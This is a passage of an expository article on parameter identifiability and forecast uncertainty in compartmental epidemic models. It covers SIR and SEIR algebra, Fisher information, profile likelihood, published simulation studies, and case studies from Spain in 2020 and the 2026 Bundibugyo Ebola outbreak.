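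A parameter is practically identifiable if the real data, with their noise and gaps, restrict it to a usefully narrow range. Kiss and Simon (2023), in *On Parameter Identifiability in Network-Based Epidemic Models*, write the relation between the parameters and the observed features of an epidemic, such as its growth rate and final size, as equations F(θ) = 0. They call the problem practically unidentifiable if, for any positive tolerance ε, however small, a large set of parameter values satisfies |F(θ)| < ε, even if only one combination of values satisfies the equations exactly. Most authors use a looser standard, and Mattamira and Feldman note that the field has no agreed threshold. How narrow the range must be depends on the decision at stake.

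Structural identifiability is necessary for practical identifiability but doesn't guarantee it. According to *A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia*, a perfect record of new infections determines both β and γ in the SIR model, but the early data barely constrain them.

Kiss and Simon also show that the problem gets worse once a model includes people's contacts. In the SIR model, as in the German one, the data determine only the product of the number of contacts and the infection rate per contact. In a network model, where each person has particular contacts, the data can in principle determine the two separately. But they found that networks with an average of 2.5, 6 or 8.5 contacts per person produced almost the same epidemic curve when each had a suitable infection rate. By their formula, R0 in these three epidemics is about 1.3, 2.5 and 2.9.

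### Checking the equations

The usual test of structural identifiability, the differential-algebra method, needs no data. The modeller chooses a quantity y that health authorities can observe and eliminates every other compartment from the equations, leaving one equation in only y, its rates of change and the parameters. Perfect data would give y and its rates of change at every moment, which is normally enough to determine the coefficients of this equation. The parameters are structurally identifiable if only one set of values can produce those coefficients.

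In the SIR model, suppose the authorities observe the infectious fraction, so y = I, and let a prime stand for a rate of change.

1. The equation for I gives the unseen susceptible fraction: S = (y′/y + γ)/β.
2. Substituting this into the equation for S gives (y′/y)′ = −β·y′ − βγ·y.
3. The coefficients are β and βγ. The first gives β, and dividing the second by the first gives γ, so both parameters are globally identifiable.

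If the authorities see only an unknown fraction p of the infectious people, then y = pI and the coefficients become β/p and βγ/p. Their ratio still gives γ, but β and p appear only as β/p, so the coefficients can't determine them separately. Knowing how the epidemic began can resolve this. If everyone was susceptible at the start, the early growth rate equals β − γ, which gives β and then p.

That solution no longer works when an unknown share of people were already immune. Bergström, Favero and Britton (2026) proved in *Identifiability in Epidemic Models with Prior Immunity and Under-Reporting* that when γ is known, the curve of reported cases determines only β/p and β(1 − π), where π is the share immune at the start. An epidemic with an R0 of 1.9, 30% prior immunity and 40% reporting therefore produces exactly the same reported curve as one with an R0 of 1.33, no prior immunity and 28%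 reporting. (The paper's example gives 1.14 and 24% for the second epidemic, but with those values the two epidemics would not have the same β(1 − π).) A modeller who assumed that nobody was immune would get a perfect fit but an R0 that is much too low.

Adding a latent period creates a different ambiguity. Campillo-Funollet and Van Yperen (2026), in *Comprehensive identifiability analysis and reliable parameter estimation for an SEIR model*, applied the same method to the SEIR model, which adds the exposed compartment. When the data are the number of infectious people, the coefficients determine β, the sum σ + γ and the product σγ, where 1/σ is the latent period. Swapping σ and γ changes neither the sum nor the product, so a latent period of 3.3 days followed by 10 infectious days can give exactly the same curve as one of 10 days followed by 3.3 infectious days, provided the starting numbers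 change too.

When a standard search was run from a million starting points on data generated with the 3.3-day latent period, about 80% of the searches ended at the swapped values. In this example a careful modeller could have rejected those values, because they require 210% of the population to be susceptible at the start. That check can fail when the reporting rate is unknown, because the search can then rescale every compartment. The swap does not change the effect of a cut in transmission, because the current reproduction number is 1.4 under both sets of values. But an authority deciding how long exposed people should stay in quarantine needs to know which value is the latent period.

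These results depend on what the authorities observe and what the modeller knows beforehand. When the data are new cases, *A Tutorial on Structural Identifiability of Epidemic Models Using StructuralIdentifiability.jl* (2025) finds that every parameter in the SEIR model is identifiable if the starting numbers are known, but that β and the population size are unidentifiable if they are not. Software now does the algebra, but it can give a wrong answer if the modeller sets up the problem carelessly. Liyanage and colleagues show this with the growth curve dC/dt = rC^α, where C is the cumulative number of cases. The software cannot handle the power α directly, so the user has to introduce an extra variable. If that variable stands for rC^α, r is identifiable, but if it stands for C^α alone, r appears unidentifiable because the rewritten model permits curves that the original excludes.

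### Checking what real data can determine

The Fisher information matrix gives a quick answer to the practical question. It measures how strongly the expected data respond to small changes in each parameter, relative to the noise:

F_ij = Σ (1/V_t) × (∂x_t/∂θ_i) × (∂x_t/∂θ_j)

Here x_t is the expected count on day t, V_t is its variance, and the sum runs over all days. The inverse of the matrix approximates the variances of the parameter estimates. If two parameters affect the data in nearly the same way, the matrix is nearly singular and the variances are very large.

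In the city above, suppose the starting level of the curve is a free parameter of its own. A small increase in β then changes the expected count on day t by t·x_t for each unit of increase, and a small increase in γ changes it by −t·x_t. The part of the matrix for β and γ is a multiple of

| | β | γ |
|---|---|---|
| β | 1 | −1 |
| γ | −1 | 1 |

This matrix has no inverse, because raising β and γ by the same amount does not change the fit. The data still determine the growth rate, r = β − γ, very well. If the 3,600 cases have only Poisson variation, a 95% interval for r runs from about 0.192 to 0.208. Modellers call well-determined combinations such as β − γ "stiff" and poorly determined ones such as β + γ "sloppy".

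More weeks of purely exponential growth would narrow the interval for r but would not separate β from γ. In *Fractional Order or False Memory*, Hossain and Alam (2026) proved a more general result for a version of the SIR model with an extra parameter that makes current transmission depend on the epidemic's whole past. When parameter sets have the same growth rate and starting level, the information available to tell them apart never exceeds a fixed limit, however long the early phase lasts. In the ordinary SIR model, that limit is zero. In their simulations, parameter sets that fit the early data equally well produced epidemic peaks that differed by 75%.

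The Fisher matrix describes only the neighbourhood of one set of values, and it treats the model as a straight line there. Profile likelihood, the method of fixing one parameter at several values and refitting the others, covers the whole range. The modeller plots the best likelihood at each fixed value:

PL(θ_i) = max L(θ), taken over all the other parameters

A 95% interval includes every value at which the logarithm of the profile likelihood is within about 1.9 of its maximum. When γ is fixed at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, refitting β to the early data gives 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6, and the likelihood is the same each time. The profile is therefore flat, and the interval includes every non-negative value of γ. An exactly flat profile suggests a structural problem, while a shallow curve that never falls far enough to end the interval on one side suggests that the data are too few or too noisy.

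Mattamira and Feldman object that profile likelihood needs a correct likelihood and that it may miss interactions because it examines one parameter at a time. The first objection is serious, but the second is weaker because the method refits the other parameters at each value of the one being examined, so they can compensate for its changes. This is how a flat profile reveals the trade-off between β and γ. A single profile doesn't show the shape of the joint region of well-fitting values, though, so modellers should also plot how the refitted parameters change along the profile.

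The most intuitive test is the Monte Carlo method, which means fitting the model repeatedly to simulated data:

1. Choose a set of parameter values and run the model.
2. Add random noise to the output to make several hundred artificial data sets.
3. Fit the model to each of them.
4. Look at how widely the estimates scatter around the values chosen in step 1.

If the estimates scatter widely, real data of the same kind cannot determine the parameter. The test assumes the model is exactly right, so its results are a best case.

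### How much the estimates scatter

Roosa and Chowell (2019), in *Assessing parameter identifiability in compartmental dynamic models using a computational approach*, applied this test to four models, using 200 simulated series of daily cases for each. They first estimated one parameter with the others fixed at their true values, then added more parameters to the estimation one at a time.

The simplest model was an SEIR model of the 1918 influenza in San Francisco. When all three of its rates were estimated, the 95% interval for β was 0.516 to 0.636 (true value 0.56), and the interval for R0 was 2.286 to 2.317 (true value 2.3). An influenza model for Geneva also included people without symptoms and hospital patients. When more than three of its parameters were estimated, the data determined none of them well, and the interval for the share of people who become ill did not contain the true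 value of 60%. The interval for R0 was still less than 0.2 wide.

A model of the 1995 Ebola outbreak in Congo, which has separate transmission rates for the community, hospitals and funerals, gave the worst results. Fitting all three rates together gave an interval of 0 to 0.614 for hospitals, where the true value was 0.113, and 0.097 to 1.341 for funerals, where it was 1.093. A health ministry could not have used such estimates to choose between safer burials and better hospital hygiene. With five parameters fitted, even R0 was uncertain. Its interval ran from 0.68 to 2.82, which includes epidemics that die out by themselves. In a 16-parameter Zika model with six parameters fitted, the interval for the length of one stage of the illness ran from under 2 days to 21, but the interval for R0 was only 1.480 to 1.486.

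R0 could therefore still be estimated reliably in three of the four models. This doesn't contradict the three pairs, which agree only on early growth. A full epidemic curve also includes the slowdown as susceptible people run out, which helps to determine R0. Roosa and Chowell also fixed the population size at its true value and started every search within 0.1 of the right answers, which made the test easier.

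Karami, Smirnova and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models*, proposed a common scale for such results, the practical identifiability index. For a parameter with a 95% interval from L to U,

PII = log10(U/L)

An index of 1 means that the top of the interval is ten times the bottom. The paper calls a parameter tightly constrained below 0.1, weakly constrained from 0.1 to 1, and poorly constrained from 1 upwards. If a modeller knows only that γ lies between 0.1 and 0.4, its index is about 0.6.

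They tested three growth curves and five compartmental models with three kinds of noise. For each combination they simulated 500 data sets and refitted the model 300 times to each. At the longest observation period, 104 of 135 parameter estimates were tightly constrained, 30 weakly and one poorly. The poorly constrained parameter was the transmission rate of people without symptoms, who never appeared in the simulated data. The upper end of its interval was 18 times the lower end.

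Of the 104 tight intervals, which were meant to contain the true value 95% of the time, 27 contained it less than 90% of the time. A narrow interval can therefore be wrong, and the index cannot detect this. The index also depends on the assumed noise. In a fit to 63 days of real influenza cases from San Francisco, the index was finite under Poisson noise. Under a noise model that allows extra scatter, the lower end of the interval for the recovery rate reached zero, which makes the index infinite.

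Mattamira and Feldman studied the effect of noise directly. Most Monte Carlo tests add an independent random error to each day's count, which represents only mistakes in counting. In a real outbreak, who infects whom also depends on chance, and a few more or fewer early infections shift the whole curve. They simulated outbreaks with this kind of randomness in a population of 1,000 for 16 combinations of recovery rate and R0, then calculated 68% confidence regions in several ways.

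| Simulated data behind the region | How often a 68% region contained the true values |
|---|---|
| Full simulation of chance infections | 63–77% |
| Smooth curve with independent 10% daily errors | 0–28% |
| Smooth curve with independent 20% daily errors | 1–74% |
| Smooth curve shifted in time and rescaled at random | 60–79% |

The regions based on independent errors did worst when R0 was low. In one comparison, estimates of the transmission rate varied by 9.6% under the full simulation but by 1.0% with independent 10% daily errors, so the usual test would have made the parameter look almost ten times as well determined as it was. According to the paper, independent errors should be adequate in large populations with fast transmission, where chance matters less. A national epidemic may meet those conditions at its height, but the first weeks in any single town do not. The same problem may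 affect Roosa and Chowell's intervals, since their Poisson errors were also independent from day to day.

Parameters for human behaviour are even harder to estimate, because the data contain no information about them until people react to the epidemic. Osi and Ghaffarzadegan (2024), in *Parameter estimation in behavioral epidemic models with endogenous societal risk-response*, used an SEIR model in which people reduce their contacts when recent deaths rise. They simulated 100 epidemics and estimated the infection rate, people's sensitivity to deaths, and the time people take to notice the risk. After 60 days, the estimated infection rate was already accurate, but both behavioural estimates were unreliable, even though the model was correct and the death counts were exact. People had not yet reacted to the deaths. The behavioural estimates became accurate only after the first wave.

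### Remedies and what they assume

The easiest remedy is to fix a parameter at a value from outside studies. If clinical research shows an infectious period of five days, then γ is 0.2, the growth rate gives β = 0.4, and R0 is 2. In Bergström and colleagues' example, knowing any one of the transmission rate, the reporting fraction and the prior immunity determines the other two.

This assumes that the outside value holds for this virus in this population. If people actually remain infectious for ten days, R0 is 3, but a model that assumes five days fits the early curve equally well and gives a narrow interval around 2, so the mistake can't be detected from the fit. The infectious period in a model also depends on behaviour, because people who isolate at the first symptom stop infecting others while they are still ill. A prior that covers the plausible values is safer than a single number.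 If γ could be anything from 0.1 to 0.4, R0 is between 1.5 and 3, which is less precise but reflects the uncertainty in γ.

Adding a second kind of data works when the new data respond differently to the parameters in question. Bergström and colleagues show that a survey of prior immunity, or of how many people are currently infected, separates the three quantities that case counts alone cannot. Karami and colleagues fitted an SEIR model to the numbers of infectious and recovered people as well as new cases, which often lowered a parameter's index from above 1 to below 1. Osi and Ghaffarzadegan added contact rates to deaths. With 120 days of both, the error in projecting the next year's deaths was 79% lower than with 60 days of deaths alone. With 120 days of deaths alone, it was 36% lower. Adding contact rates to 60 days of deaths reduced the error by only 8%, and adding them to a year of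 deaths made no difference.

The new series must have a known relation to the model. Using a survey of immunity means assuming that the sample is representative and that the test detects protection. Osi and Ghaffarzadegan gave their model exact contact rates, but in practice modellers have phone movements or questionnaires, which measure contacts indirectly. Hospital admissions add another unknown, the chance that an infected person needs admission. A second series may also not be enough. *Structural identifiability analysis of epidemic models based on differential equations* (2022) describes a model with nine unknown parameters that remains structurally unidentifiable from new cases and hospitalisations together. One of the model's rates does not appear in the equation that links the two series.

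A modeller can also estimate only the combinations of parameters that the data determine. Campillo-Funollet and Van Yperen rewrote the SEIR model in terms of β, σ + γ and σγ. In the test where 80% of the searches had gone to the swapped values, every search then reached the same answer. The rewritten model still doesn't show which period is the latent one and which is the infectious one, so this approach helps only when the question depends on the combinations alone.

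## How much of the epidemic must be seen first

The city's three possible epidemics, with R0 at 3, 2 and 1.5, look alike only until the virus begins to run out of susceptible people. Once a share x of the population has caught the disease, the growth rate falls from β − γ to β(1 − x) − γ. The fall, βx, depends on β and not on γ, so it can show which epidemic is the real one. It is very small at first:

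| R0 | Growth rate at the start | After 1% have caught it | After 10% | After 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.200 | 0.197 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.200 | 0.196 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 1.5 | 0.200 | 0.194 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

When 1% of people have been infected, the growth rates differ by at most 0.003, but the 95% interval for the growth rate from the city's 3,600 recorded cases was 0.016 wide. A modeller can begin to tell the growth rates apart once 10% have been infected, which is 100,000 people in a city of a million. The modeller also has to know what share of infections the authorities record and be sure that growth isn't slowing because people have become more careful.

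### Fits to simulated epidemics

In *Identifiability of Infection Model Parameters Early in an Epidemic*, Sauer, Berry and colleagues (2021) simulated an SEIR epidemic in a population of a million, so that they knew its three true rates, and tested how much daily case data they needed to estimate them. They ran 1,000 searches from starting points scattered by about 50% around the true values. With data from days 50 to 100, over 95% of the searches came within 0.1% of the true values. With data from days 0 to 50, the searches ended at widely different values, and MCMC did no better. They then fixed the infectious period at its true value and lengthened the record in steps. Their estimates of the other two rates became accurate only as the record approached the peak, between days 60 and 80.

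Before the peak, the numbers of exposed and infectious people grow in a fixed proportion to each other. Sauer and colleagues proved that a surface of parameter sets then gives the same curve, and R0 varies widely across that surface. A modeller needs two of the three rates from other sources to work out the third.

Melikechi, Young and colleagues (2021) got a more pessimistic result in *Limits of epidemic prediction using SIR models*. They simulated an SIR epidemic in a population of 10 million with an R0 of 3, added random errors to the daily counts up to the peak on day 120, and fitted β and γ to those counts. Over 1,000 repetitions, the estimates of R0 ranged from 1.88 to 5.01, even though more than half the population had been infected by the last day of data. The estimates of β − γ stayed close to the true value.

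The size of the errors explains much of the difference between the two studies. Melikechi and colleagues used the same typical error for every day, about 32,000 cases, which is more than the daily count until about day 85. Sauer's group used either exact data or data that varied only because infection is random.

Melikechi and colleagues also derived a formula for how easily a test can distinguish two removal rates, γ and γ + d, when the growth rate is known. If the test wrongly rejects the true value 5% of the time, the chance that it misses the difference is about

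1 − Φ(−1.64 + p·|d|·√T/σ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, p is the share of infections reported, T is the number of days of data, and σ is the typical error in the daily count divided by the number of infectious people. With 60 days of data, complete reporting and σ = 0.2, the test misses a difference of 0.042 half the time, so if the true R0 is 3, it will often fail to rule out 2.2 or 6.1. Halving the detectable difference takes four times as many days, or 240, but this epidemic peaks after 120.

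An error of σ = 0.2 is a pessimistic assumption, since with these parameters it is about as large as the daily count itself. But the formula optimistically assumes that the modeller knows exactly how many people were infectious on day 0, which nobody does in a real outbreak.

The researchers then fitted the model to New York City's reported cases from 29 February to 14 March 2020, for which they had to assume what share of infections was reported. The best-fitting R0 was 1.03 if 1% were reported, 1.39 if 10% were, and 3.58 if 25% were, but the growth rate stayed between 0.59 and 0.66 per day across all the shares they tried. The 1% fit requires people to be infectious for about 76 minutes, so it can be rejected on medical grounds but not from the case counts. The growth rate is also doubtful, because the city was rapidly expanding its testing at the time.

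Case, Young and Hébert-Dufresne (2023), in *Accurately summarizing an outbreak using epidemiological models takes time*, compared how quickly eight quantities become clear. Their simulated SIR outbreak starts with 1% of people infectious and 39% immune, and it peaks on about day 9. For each quantity u, with true value u*, they calculated

δ = average of [log P(u* | data) − log P(u*)]

which measures how much more probable the data make the true value than it was under the prior.

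Estimates of the growth rate improved fastest. By the peak, the true growth rate, peak height and peak date were on average more than 20 times as probable as before the outbreak. The gain for the peak date is less impressive, because by then the data already extend to the peak. Estimates of R0 and the outbreak's final size improved much more slowly, and those of β slowest. Information about γ accumulated mainly after the peak, when infections decline at a rate close to γ.

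Case and colleagues found that increasing testing from 10 to 40 observations in a given period added little information if the period ended before the epidemic's peak, but considerably more if it ended later. They also tried 35 combinations of transmission rate and initial susceptible share, using data up to the day after each peak. Mild outbreaks were generally the hardest to learn from. In a quarter of the combinations, the data on average made the true susceptible share slightly less probable than under the prior.

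Sauer's group assumed that everyone was susceptible at the start, while Case and colleagues had to estimate the susceptible share. This probably explains why Case and colleagues' parameters were still uncertain after the peak. Assuming that everyone is susceptible is reasonable for a new virus but not for influenza.

### Spain in March 2020

Forecasting real epidemics is harder because governments intervene before susceptible people run out. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, fitted an SIR model with an extra compartment for people in lockdown to Spain's official case counts. In their model, infections decline only if R0, multiplied by the share of people who remain outside lockdown, is below 1. Above that threshold, infections still grow exponentially, but more slowly than before the lockdown. The curve bends in both cases, so the bend doesn't show whether the lockdown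 is strong enough to make infections decline.

The model, fitted to data up to 29 March, gave a 26% chance that existing measures would make infections peak and a 74% chance that they would only slow growth. The 95% band for active cases included both a flattening curve and continued exponential growth. Spain closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, and active cases peaked around 18 April. The forecast assumed unchanged measures, so the peak does not refute it. The 26% isn't a precise probability, because the median fitted values imply an implausible R0 of about 20 and an infectious period of 48 days.

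To check whether poor data were to blame, Castro and colleagues generated error-free data from their own model, using parameters for which the lockdown fails. Fitting the model to the growth phase still produced a wide range of trajectories and a 3% chance that the lockdown would work. Some of this spread probably comes from the fitting method, which allowed for errors of unknown size even though the data had none.

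Forecasts remained uncertain even after the peak. A model fitted to data up to the peak forecast poorly beyond about two weeks. With three more weeks of data, the estimated date on which active cases would fall below 1,000 still had a range of about three months, centred on the end of October.

### Lack of information, sensitivity and chance

These studies involve separate problems that are easy to confuse, and each has its own remedy.

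The city's three epidemics fit the early data equally well because those data contain too little information to tell them apart. More data of the same kind helps little before the peak, so a different kind is needed.

Sensitivity means that a small error in a parameter causes a large error in the forecast, even when the data have determined that parameter well. If the growth rate is wrong by Δr, a forecast for t days ahead is wrong by a factor of e^(Δr·t). In the city, where the data determine r to within 0.008, this error is at most 12% after two weeks but can reach 62% after two months. A 10% error in the initial number of cases remains a 10% error as long as growth is exponential, whereas in chaotic weather models a small error in the starting state grows until the forecast is worthless.

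Forecasts are most sensitive to parameter errors near R = 1, where a small error can switch the forecast between growth and decline. The sensitivity also depends on how the errors in different parameters combine. Sauer and colleagues started from a wrong but well-fitting parameter set and changed its values at random by 10%. The 30 resulting epidemics varied widely. When they made similar changes but adjusted β to keep the growth rate the same, the epidemics stayed much closer to the true one. Forecasters can limit the resulting errors by estimating the growth rate well, forecasting only a short way ahead and refitting often.

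Chance can make an epidemic hard to forecast even when the modeller knows every parameter exactly. Rojas-Venegas, Gallarta-Sáenz and colleagues (2024), in *Quantum-like approaches unveil the intrinsic limits of predictability in compartmental models*, calculated the probability of every possible state of an epidemic over time. One example starts with a single case in a population of 1,000, has an R0 of 6, and lets people catch the disease again after recovering. The ordinary equations, which leave out chance, put about 40% of people in the infectious state on day 15, but the full calculation gives a significant probability that almost nobody is infectious that day. The uncertainty was greatest in the middle of the outbreak, when hospitals most need a forecast.

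In simple models of this kind, an outbreak that starts with one case dies out by chance with a probability of about 1/R0, which is 17% if R0 is 6 and 50% if it is 2. With 25 cases at the start, extinction is very unlikely unless R0 is close to 1, but chance still affects how fast the outbreak grows. Bergström and colleagues simulated 100 major outbreaks, all with the same parameters, 25 initial cases and a population of 10,000. The estimated growth rates had a mean of 0.312 and a standard deviation of 0.055.

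Data collected beforehand cannot remove this uncertainty, so a forecaster can only report it. CDC (2026), the US public health agency, did this when it projected that year's Ebola outbreak in central Africa. It ran 500 simulations for each assumed level of patient isolation and published the percentage that ended in each range of outbreak sizes.

### Data that shorten the wait

Random sampling can provide information that case counts lack. While growth is exponential, the share of all people infected so far who are still infectious is r/β in the SIR model. In the city, this share is two thirds if R0 is 3, half if it is 2 and a third if it is 1.5. A survey that tests a random sample for both current infection and antibodies could therefore distinguish the three epidemics before growth slows.

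If 3.6% of the city has caught the virus, a sample of 1,000 people would contain about 36 who have had it, of whom 24, 18 or 12 would still be infectious. Those numbers are too close to tell apart confidently, so the survey would need several thousand people. Antibodies also take a week or more to appear, and swabs can remain positive after a person stops being infectious. If the antibody test wrongly gives a positive result for 1% of uninfected people, it adds about 10 false positives to the 36 real ones.

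A survey of 1,000 people is enough for the simpler task of finding out how many infections the authorities have missed. About 4 people in the sample would have had the virus if the city's 3,600 recorded cases were all there were, and about 36 if those cases were a tenth of the total.

Bergström and colleagues measured what such surveys add in their 100 simulated outbreaks, where the true R0 was 1.9. They used the early growth rate and final total of reported cases, and assumed that the infectious period was known. Testing 1,000 random people for immunity at the start gave an average R0 estimate of 1.88, with a standard deviation of 0.09. Testing 1,000 people for infection at the peak, to estimate the share of cases reported, gave 1.82, with a standard deviation of 0.29. The second survey was less precise because fewer people are infectious at the peak than were immune at the start. Both estimates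 need the final total, so the study does not show how early in an outbreak surveys would help.

Contact studies help in another way. Researchers who trace who infected whom, and when, can estimate the latent period L and the infectious period D directly. Sauer and colleagues cite a formula from the SARS epidemic of 2003 that combines them with the growth rate:

R0 = 1 + (L + D)r + L·D·r²

With a growth rate r of 0.2 per day, a latent period L of 3 days and an infectious period D of 5 days, R0 is 3.2. If the studies show only that L is between 2 and 4 days and D between 3 and 7, R0 lies between 2.2 and 4.3. This range is wide, but it is available weeks before the peak.

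The studies are hard to complete in time. *Avoidable errors in the modeling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens* (2014) points out that clinical and household data are rare at the start of an outbreak, which is why modellers use case counts.

### The size of an Ebola outbreak in 2026

Inference about the recent Bundibugyo Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo relied on very little data. By 20 May 2026 the country had reported 516 suspected cases, including 131 deaths, but laboratories had confirmed only eight cases in Ituri, the province at the centre of the outbreak. Two travellers from Ituri had tested positive in Uganda.

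McCabe, Ebbarnezh and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of the size of the Ebola outbreak caused by Bundibugyo virus*, used the two travellers to estimate the total:

cases = cases detected abroad / (daily chance of travelling × days from infection to detection)

About 1,871 of Ituri's 4.4 million people crossed into Uganda each day. If detection takes 15 days, each case has a 0.64% chance of being detected there, so the two cases found in Uganda imply about 313 in total, with a 95% interval of 39 to 870. A separate calculation from the 131 deaths gave 678 cases under the main assumptions and 474 to 1,386 under others. The team concluded that there had probably been 400 to 900 cases but could not exclude more than 1,000. Epistorm, a modelling group at Northeastern University, used different travel data and estimated a median of 773 cases from the two exported ones, with a 90% interval of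 237 to 1,811.

The travel method assumes that infected people travel as often as anyone else and stay abroad long enough for doctors to detect them. Kim, Mills and Donnelly (2026), in *Cross-border travel patterns affect magnitude estimates for the Ebola Bundibugyo epidemic*, found that both assumptions were wrong. In a border survey from March 2020, 65% of trips from the region to Uganda lasted less than a day, so most infected travellers would have gone home before anyone detected the disease. Uganda had reported more imported cases by the time of their analysis. Using the first three, a 15-day delay and Ituri as the source, they estimated 460 cases if every trip was long and 2,515 (626 to 6,523) with the real mix of trips.

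All 15 imported cases that Uganda had confirmed by 21 June were people who had crossed the border to seek medical care, so none fitted the assumption about travel. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation with zero imported cases, which gives only an upper limit. That limit was 1,610 cases with the real mix of trips and 294 if every trip was long. The figure of 294 is hard to believe, because *Ebola outbreak caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports 344 confirmed cases in the source country by 3 June.

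This is a fair example of estimating from little data, although it concerns an outbreak's current size, not its future course. The confidence intervals were wide even though they accounted only for the randomness of a few exported cases. Varying the assumed trip length changed the central estimate more than fivefold, and the researchers could check that assumption only with information about why and for how long people cross the border.

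## Why a forecast can be good when its parameters are not

Suppose the city with three possible epidemics wants to know only how many new infections to expect a week from now. At a growth rate of 0.2 per day, all three pairs of β and γ predict about four times today's number, so the modeller can make this forecast without knowing whether R0 is 3, 2 or 1.5.

The main defence of models with many poorly known parameters is that a forecast depends on certain combinations of the parameters. If the data determine those combinations, the individual values can be badly wrong without harming the forecast. *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (Transtrum, Machta and colleagues, 2015) gives the condition that the prediction must depend on the same stiff combinations as the data, meaning those to which the data are most sensitive. A modeller can check this for each prediction,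 and the same fitted model may meet the condition for some predictions but not others.

### Calculating the uncertainty of a prediction

Let q be any quantity that the modeller wants to predict. Gutenkunst, Casey and colleagues (2007), in *Extracting falsifiable predictions from sloppy models*, give an approximate formula for its variance:

Var(q) ≈ (∇q)ᵀ F⁻¹ (∇q)

Here ∇q, the gradient of q, lists how much q changes for a small change in each parameter, and F⁻¹ is the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which approximates the variances and covariances of the parameter estimates. The formula is easier to read if the modeller measures changes along the stiff and sloppy directions instead of along the original parameters. It then becomes a sum with one term for each direction k:

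Var(q) ≈ Σ (g_k × s_k)²

The first factor, g_k, is the change in q for a step of length 1 in that direction, and s_k is the standard deviation that remains along it after fitting the data. A term is small if the data determine the direction well or if the prediction hardly depends on it. The prediction is therefore poor only if it depends on a direction that the data determine poorly.

In the city, a step in the stiff direction raises β and lowers γ by the same amount, and a step in the sloppy direction raises both equally. A step of length 1 changes each parameter by 1/√2, or 0.71. Suppose the estimates centre on β = 0.4 and γ = 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.0035 in the stiff direction and 0.1 in the sloppy one. The stiff standard deviation is slightly more than Poisson noise in the city's 3,600 cases would produce. The sloppy one has to come from evidence other than the case counts,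 such as clinical evidence that people stay infectious for between 3 and 16 days.

1. Current growth is β − γ. A step in the stiff direction changes it by 1.41 and a step in the sloppy direction does not change it at all. Its standard deviation is 1.41 × 0.0035, or about 0.005 per day.
2. Growth after a 40% cut in transmission is 0.6β − γ. The two steps change it by 1.13 and 0.283, so its standard deviation is √((1.13 × 0.0035)² + (0.283 × 0.1)²), or about 0.029 per day.

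The forecast after the cut is nearly six times as uncertain as the forecast with no change, although both use the same model and data. If nothing changes for thirty days, the 95% range for daily infections on the last day extends about 34% above the central forecast. After the cut, daily infections a month later could be anywhere from 0.6 to 18 times today's number, so the modeller cannot tell the city whether the measure would be enough.

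The uncertainty increases with the size of the change, from 0.008 for a 10% cut to 0.050 for a 70% cut. The same calculation covers long forecasts without any new measure, because once a share x of the population has caught the disease, the growth rate is β(1 − x) − γ, as if a measure had cut β by x. The forecast growth rate is therefore as uncertain when 40% of people have been infected as it is after a 40% cut. Even a short forecast can fail in the first days of an outbreak, when there are too few cases to determine the growth rate. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021), which is about the difficulty of forecasting with growth curves, points out that forecasters who use sloppy models still need enough data to determine the stiff parameters.

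Some interventions are easy to forecast by this criterion. If a testing programme finds and isolates 10% of all infectious people every day, including those without symptoms, the growth rate falls to β − γ − 0.1. Its standard deviation stays at 0.005, provided the modeller is sure of the 10%. The difficulty of a forecast therefore depends on the direction in which an intervention changes the parameters, and a new measure can change them along the stiff direction.

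Scores for single parameters don't show whether a combination of them is well constrained. In this example, β scores 0.3 and γ scores 0.7 on the practical identifiability index of Karami and colleagues, which puts both in the "weakly constrained" class, but their difference scores 0.04 and is tightly constrained.

The variance formula is exact for the growth rate, which is a simple sum of the parameters. It can be wrong for the height of a peak or the total number of deaths, which are not simple sums. Gutenkunst, Casey and their co-authors compared the formula with full MCMC sampling for the activity of one protein in a cell model and found that the formula greatly exaggerated the uncertainty. They warn that it can also understate the uncertainty, which may be worse, because a modeller might then reject a model that is consistent with the data. The formula takes little computation and shows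 which combinations of parameters matter, but sampling is safer for estimating the width of an interval.

### Evidence from cell biology

Most of the evidence about sloppy models comes from systems biology, where modellers use equations much like the epidemic ones to track the amounts of proteins and other molecules in a cell. Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues (2007) tested 17 published models in *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*, each with about ten to more than two hundred parameters. They calculated how far every molecule's curve would move if the parameters changed slightly from their published values, and used this to find how sensitive the model was in each direction of parameter space.

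All 17 models were sloppy. In all but one, the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the sensitivity matrix differed by a factor of more than a million. The distance a parameter combination can vary for a given effect on the model's behaviour is proportional to one over the square root of its eigenvalue, so the sloppiest combination could typically vary over a thousand times as far as the stiffest. The eigenvalues were spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale, with no gap between important and unimportant combinations. Most combinations also mixed many parameters, so modellers could not simplify a model just by deleting unimportant parameters.

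More data of the same kind would not have helped much. Gutenkunst and colleagues calculated how uncertain the parameters would be if each model were exactly right and researchers had 100 data points for every parameter, each with a 10% error. In most of the models, many parameters would still be uncertain by more than 100%.

The main example of good predictions from poorly known parameters is a model of how a cell responds to growth factors, which Kevin Brown and collaborators fitted to 68 data points from 14 experiments. After the fit, the 95% interval for each of its 48 parameters still spanned more than a factor of 50. The model nevertheless gave narrow predictions of how the cell would respond to new interventions, and experiments confirmed some of them.

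Gutenkunst and colleagues then asked how precisely researchers would have to measure each parameter individually to predict as well as the fit to the 14 experiments did. One prediction, of a protein's activity when a drug blocks part of the network, involves 24 parameters. Researchers would have to measure all 24 to within about 25%, which would be hard for even one of them in a living cell. If 23 were that accurate and the last one could lie anywhere within a thousandfold range, the prediction would be nearly useless, although every parameter would still be better known than after the fit. This was true when any one of about 18 of the 24 parameters was the poorly known one.

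Fitting all the parameters together works better than measuring each one separately because the errors are correlated. If a fit to the city's early cases overestimates β, it also overestimates γ by the same amount, and the two errors cancel in the growth rate. Separate measurements of β and γ have independent errors, which do not cancel. The table compares the two approaches, assuming a standard deviation of 0.02 for each separate measurement, which is 5% of β and 10% of γ.

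| Source of information | Standard deviation of current growth | Standard deviation of growth after a 40% cut |
|---|---|---|
| Early cases, with the loose clinical evidence | 0.005 | 0.029 |
| Separate measurements of β and γ | 0.028 | 0.023 |
| Both | 0.005 | 0.007 |

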